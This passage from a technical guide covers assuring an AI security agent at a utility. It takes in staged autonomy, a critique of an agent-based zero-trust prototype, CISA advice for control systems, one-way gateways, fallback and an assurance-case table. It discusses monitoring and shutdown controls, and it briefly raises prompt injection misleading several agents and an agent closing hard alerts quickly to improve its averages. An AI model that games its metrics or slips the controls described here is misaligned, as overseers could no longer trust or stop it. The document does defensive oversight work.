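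On 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a statement on agents. It still encouraged organisations to explore agents for cyber defence. It also repeated the six agencies' advice to start with low-risk uses and expand in stages as confidence and assurance grow. Its other recommendations include isolating agents, monitoring them throughout a task and having a way to halt them.

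Evidence from real deployments would help an operator decide how quickly to extend an agent's authority. The Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios are illustrations, without named organisations or measurements. The Directorate advises buyers to ask vendors for quantified results from operational use, such as changes in the time to detect and respond to attacks. These results are independent evidence only if someone other than the vendor chose the cases and checked the outcomes. They should also include what the agent missed, because average response times would fall if the agent closed difficult alerts quickly.

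### Agents that make the access decisions

The utility's gateway applies fixed rules to its agent. In *Agentic-ZTA*, Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) instead used agents as the policy decision point, the component that allows or refuses requests. They argue that fixed rules cover only the situations foreseen by the people who wrote them, whereas an agent could read an updated policy and apply it to a new kind of request.

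In their design, one agent coordinates eight others. For each request it first consults some or all of three core agents, which check identity, certificates and known threats. Any core agent can refuse the request outright. If none does, the coordinator consults some of the five supporting agents, which examine matters such as the device's condition, recent logs and the data access policy. Each agent returns a trust score s and its confidence c in that score, both between 0 and 1. The system then computes a weighted average:

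T = Σ(c × s) / Σc

It allows the request if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network.

In one example, a drone asks to write to a shared data store. Four agents each give it a trust score of 1, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95. T is therefore 3.30/3.30, or 1, which passes the threshold of 0.85. If the last agent, which checks the data access policy, had given a score of 0 because the policy forbade the request, T would have fallen to 2.35/3.30, or about 0.71. The system would still have refused the request at a threshold of 0.85. But at 0.70, the value that Roy and colleagues mention for a less sensitive zone, the other three agents' scores would have been enough to allow the request despite the policy.

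The researchers tested the system on 160 synthetic requests for a simulated military network, 80 that it should allow and 80 that it should refuse. For comparison, they wrote the same policies as ordinary if-then rules.

| | Agents | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests allowed | 3 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Good requests refused | 5 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 100% |
| Time for one decision | 46 to 134 seconds | 0.7 milliseconds |
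| Same answer to the same request | Not guaranteed | Yes |

(The printed breakdown of results adds up to 78 and 82 requests instead of 80 and 80, apparently because two figures are swapped. Either version contains eight errors.)

With only 80 bad requests, the true share that the agents would allow could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. The test also couldn't show the main advantage that Roy and colleagues claim for agents, because it contained no new threat that the fixed rules failed to cover. The rules decided every request correctly.

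This prototype is too slow for live use. A batch of 50 requests took 82 minutes, or about 0.6 requests a minute. The design calls for rechecking every open session every ten minutes. At that speed, the system could recheck about six sessions in that time and would have none left for new requests. The tests ran without graphics processors. Using them would probably make the system considerably faster, but Roy and colleagues have not measured by how much.

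The system records each agent's reasoning, any trust score computed, and the policy rule involved, which gives auditors more information than a refusal alone. However, the researchers did not measure whether repeated requests get the same answer, and they report no test of whether a reviewer could reconstruct a decision from the record. Their account of one refusal is also inconsistent. According to the text, the certificate agent refused a drone with a cloned certificate, but in the results table that agent allowed the request and the identity agent refused it.

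Roy and colleagues did not test the agents against prompt injection or other attacks. They argue that a compromised agent could block access but could not grant it alone. This argument doesn't cover the coordinator, which chooses the agents to consult. All the agents also use the same AI model, so one injected instruction in a request might mislead several of them.

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype does not support real-time enforcement. Even with faster hardware, the utility would have little reason to replace accurate fixed rules with the prototype. An agent could instead explain refusals to analysts, or propose new rules for a person to review and a solver to check before they take effect.

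### What changes in industrial control

A wrong refusal in an office delays someone's work, but in a control room it could stop an operator from opening a breaker in time. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners have published guides on AI (*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, 2025) and access control (*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, 2026).

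Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, according to the 2026 guide. An old breaker controller may therefore execute any correctly formed command it receives, whoever sent it. CISA recommends compensating controls, which protect the device from outside. For example, remote users may have to log in to a hardened computer called a jump host, or a secure gateway may carry the old protocol inside an authenticated connection. Because the device has no defence of its own, a verifier has to test these outer controls and look for ways around them.

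An ordinary network scan may knock an old device offline, so the utility should map its control network mainly by observing traffic passively, and try forbidden connections on spare equipment. This approach gives weaker evidence than the boundary tests on its office network, because passive observation cannot reveal a route that nobody uses.

Strict timing requirements limit which safeguards can be used. CISA generally considers digital signatures safer than full encryption for OT, because operations can continue after a certificate expires if the messages are still readable. Timing also limits what an AI model can control. A protection relay on a power line typically has to act within a few hundredths of a second, and a call to a language model takes much longer.

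In the 2025 guide, CISA and its partners write that language models typically work in business networks, potentially on data exported from OT. They say these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, where safety means preventing physical harm. They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

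CISA warns that isolating OT systems can disrupt critical processes and lead to safety incidents, whereas disconnection is often a cautious choice in an office. The right response depends on the equipment affected. If an intruder reaches a safety network, shutting down operations may limit the damage to financial losses. If the intruder has compromised only an engineering workstation that is already disconnected, the operator may choose to keep operations running.

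CISA therefore recommends deciding in advance when and where to disconnect systems, and who may do it. The utility could set a rule that nobody may quarantine workstation 14 unless another working screen shows the same part of the grid. Software can enforce this rule without determining whether the agent is right about the infection.

### One-way gateways

CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out to an AI system that has no lasting access to the OT network. The utility's design doesn't yet follow this advice, because the query tool can contact control-room workstations.

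A one-way gateway, or data diode, enforces the direction of traffic in hardware. In a common design, an optical fibre connects a transmitter on the protected side to a receiver on the other. The protected side has no receiver, so data cannot return through the fibre even if the software is changed.

The utility could install such a gateway at the edge of the control-room network. Once a minute, a program inside the network would collect each workstation's running programs, recent logins and open connections, and send them out. The query tool would read this copy and no longer have access to the workstations. An attacker who took over the agent and the whole office network still could not send a command through the gateway.

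This protection has drawbacks. The copy may be a minute old, so the agent could miss a program that ran only briefly. The receiver can't request lost data, so the sender has to number its records and send each one more than once. The gateway also doesn't block harmful content in the data that leaves, so if an intruder gives a program a misleading name, that name still reaches the agent.

The gateway also blocks quarantine commands, so the control room needs its own quarantine service. The revised procedure for workstation 14 would work like this:

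1. The agent sends its request to the gateway on the office network, and the duty analyst approves it there.
2. The policy engine issues a one-time code that works only for workstation 14 and expires after five minutes.
3. The shift engineer reviews the evidence. To approve the request, she logs in to the control-room service under a separate account and types in the workstation's name and the code.
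4. The service checks the code with a secret key that it shares with the policy engine. It also checks that another screen shows the same part of the grid, then disconnects the workstation.
5. A record of the disconnection goes out through the one-way gateway to the log service.

Typing the code takes a little longer than clicking a button, but the agent no longer has any designed electronic path to the workstation. Giving the engineer a separate account follows CISA's advice not to connect office and OT identity systems directly.

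A tester can try to send data inward through the gateway, but should spend more time looking for ways around it, such as a vendor's maintenance line, an old cable between two switches, or a USB drive. CISA calls removable media a significant way for attackers to reach isolated OT systems.

### Manual fallback

The utility needs to be able to run the grid and respond to attacks without the agent. CISA and its partners recommend failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control when set thresholds are crossed. For the alert agent, the gateway could send all alerts to the analysts if the control-room data is more than five minutes old, the model's version changes unexpectedly or the log service stops accepting entries.

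The code procedure also needs a fallback, in case the policy engine is down when a workstation has to be disconnected from the network. CISA regards emergency access to OT as non-negotiable and suggests emergency accounts with short lifespans and strict auditing. The shift engineer could use one to disconnect a workstation without a code. Each use would raise an alarm, and a supervisor would review it.

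Staff also have to stay able to do the work without the agent. In the 2025 guide, CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills. The utility should measure how long analysts take per alert during its regular shifts without the agent, and compare the times over the year. If they take 12 minutes in January and 20 in June, on alerts of similar difficulty, the manual fallback is getting weaker even though it still works.

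The guide also recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors. Before approving a quarantine, the engineer could ask the operator what the workstation is doing and look at a network monitor inside the control room, since neither source depends on the agent's account.

### The completed assurance case

The utility can now complete the assurance case. The case's main claim is that no control-room workstation goes offline at the agent's request without two people's approval, and that staff can see, stop and later reconstruct what the agent does. The table assumes that the utility has made the changes above and that all its checks have passed.

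| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt | Event that requires a new check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach:** the agent and its scripts can contact only the listed systems, and nothing in the control room | A solver's proof about the firewall rules, connection tests from the sandbox, and a failed attempt to send data inward through the one-way gateway | The network map includes every cable, vendor connection and use of removable media | An unused route, or an unknown flaw in the sandbox | A change to firewall rules, tools, packages or vendor access |
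| **Credentials:** the agent's credential gives access to its three tools and nothing else | Refused logins to other systems, and a script that tried every combination of query and computer | No tool returns a password or key in its output | An attacker who controls the agent's server can keep requesting tokens until someone notices | A new tool, account or permission |
| **Logging:** a reviewer can establish each action, its authority and its result | Matching records from separate components, an intact hash chain, and roots that an outside witness holds | No action can avoid all the independent records | Changes to entries since the last root, or records lost at the one-way gateway | A log service update, a gap in record numbers or a mismatch between records |
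| **Detection:** every tool call appears on the analyst's screen within five seconds | Timed drills without warning, and alarms when testers disconnected a monitor | The drills resemble real misuse | A harmful call that looks routine | A missed drill, or a change to a monitor, the model or staffing |
| **Shutdown:** the analyst can suspend the agent within one minute | Timed rehearsals that included open connections and background programs | The analyst recognises that the agent is the cause | A slow diagnosis when the symptoms are ambiguous | A change to token lifetimes, restart settings or the suspension procedure |
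| **Quarantine:** the control-room service disconnects only the workstation that both people approved, and only if another screen covers its part of the grid | A proof about the approval rules, and refusals of wrong, expired and reused codes | The secret key is safe, and both people judge the evidence for themselves | Both people may believe false evidence | A change to the rules, the service, the approvers or a workstation's role |

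In the original design, the utility had to assume that no forgotten network route led to a control-room workstation. With the one-way gateway, it has to assume that no connection bypasses the gateway. This is easier to check because engineers can inspect every cable that leaves the control room.

The table also shows which evidence a change affects. Suppose a vendor installs a mobile modem in the control room to repair a controller remotely. This breaks the assumption behind the claim about reach. It also weakens the quarantine claim, because someone using the modem might disconnect a workstation without going through the service. The hash chain tests still hold, but the logging claim needs a new check because actions taken through the modem might not be recorded anywhere. The utility should stop relying on the main claim until engineers remove the modem or bring it under control.

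The quarantine claim covers who approved the action, not whether the workstation was infected, and two careful approvers can still make a bad decision. To support a claim about the quality of these decisions, the utility would need to investigate every quarantined workstation, report how many were healthy, and look for infected ones that nobody quarantined.

### From reading to acting alone

The case above is for an agent that acts with approval, but the utility doesn't have to start there. If it follows the Australian Signals Directorate's staged approach, each step adds claims to the case and requires new evidence:

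| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed before it starts | Change to the assurance case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read alerts and query results, and write notes that nobody acts on | Tests of reach, credentials, logging, detection and shutdown | No quarantine claim |
| Recommending | Rank alerts and suggest actions to analysts | A comparison with analysts' own decisions, and prompt injection tests | Adds a claim about the quality of its advice |
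| Acting with approval | Submit quarantine requests that a service carries out after approval | Tests of the quarantine service, drills with bad requests and a review of physical hazards | Adds the quarantine claim |
| Acting alone | Quarantine some office computers without approval | A long record of correct requests, tested limits and a tested return to human approval | Replaces human approval with claims about the error rate and the limits |

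A read-only agent can still cause harm because it sends some of what it reads to the company that hosts the model. The first stage therefore needs most of the security evidence. This stage also lets the utility measure the agent's judgement while nobody relies on that judgement.

For the comparison in the second stage, analysts should record their own decision on each alert before they see the agent's. Otherwise, a high rate of agreement might only show that they defer to the agent. The cases where an analyst and the agent disagree are the most useful, and a senior analyst should settle them without knowing which answer came from the agent. The test set also needs attacks, which are rare in ordinary alerts, so the utility would have to add past incidents and staged ones.

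The third stage depends on whether approvers refuse bad requests. To test this, the utility could plant 20 requests for healthy spare workstations among real ones over several months. If the approvers refuse only 15, the agent should go back to recommending until the utility has improved the approval screen or the training. The review of physical hazards should cover each workstation separately.

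Letting the agent act without approval would save time. In the earlier example, the two approvals for workstation 14 took almost three minutes, long enough for some malicious software to spread. Suppose the agent has made 400 requests to quarantine office computers, and later investigation shows that six were healthy. That is an error rate of 1.5%, with a plausible range of about 0.6% to 3.2%. If the agent quarantined ten computers a day without approval, it would wrongly disconnect about one a week, or more than two at the top of the range. The utility might accept this for ordinary laptops but not for the emergency call centre's computers.

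That record doesn't show what happens when an attacker deliberately triggers quarantines, so the gateway also needs fixed limits. It could allow the agent to quarantine only listed laptops with an open high-severity alert, and require a person's approval again after the third quarantine in a shift. Testers can check these limits with a script. Even if an attacker fully controlled the agent, it could disconnect only three laptops per shift without approval.

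The evidence from office laptops does not justify letting the agent act alone in the control room. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose the agent handles 900 control-room alerts a month, of which one involves a real infection. If it wrongly quarantined the workstation in 1% of the other cases, it would cut off about nine healthy workstations for every infected one. Each mistake could also have irreversible physical consequences.

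The agent should also move down a stage when the evidence for its current stage no longer holds, such as when its model is replaced. The agent could then spend two weeks only making recommendations, while analysts compare them with their own decisions. The gateway can enforce this by refusing the agent's quarantine requests during that time.

Some of this work may not need an agent. CISA and its partners recommend considering whether an established technology meets the need before adopting AI. If the monitoring system already recognises a particular malicious program, a fixed rule could disconnect a laptop infected with it at once, and the utility could check in advance exactly when the rule would apply.
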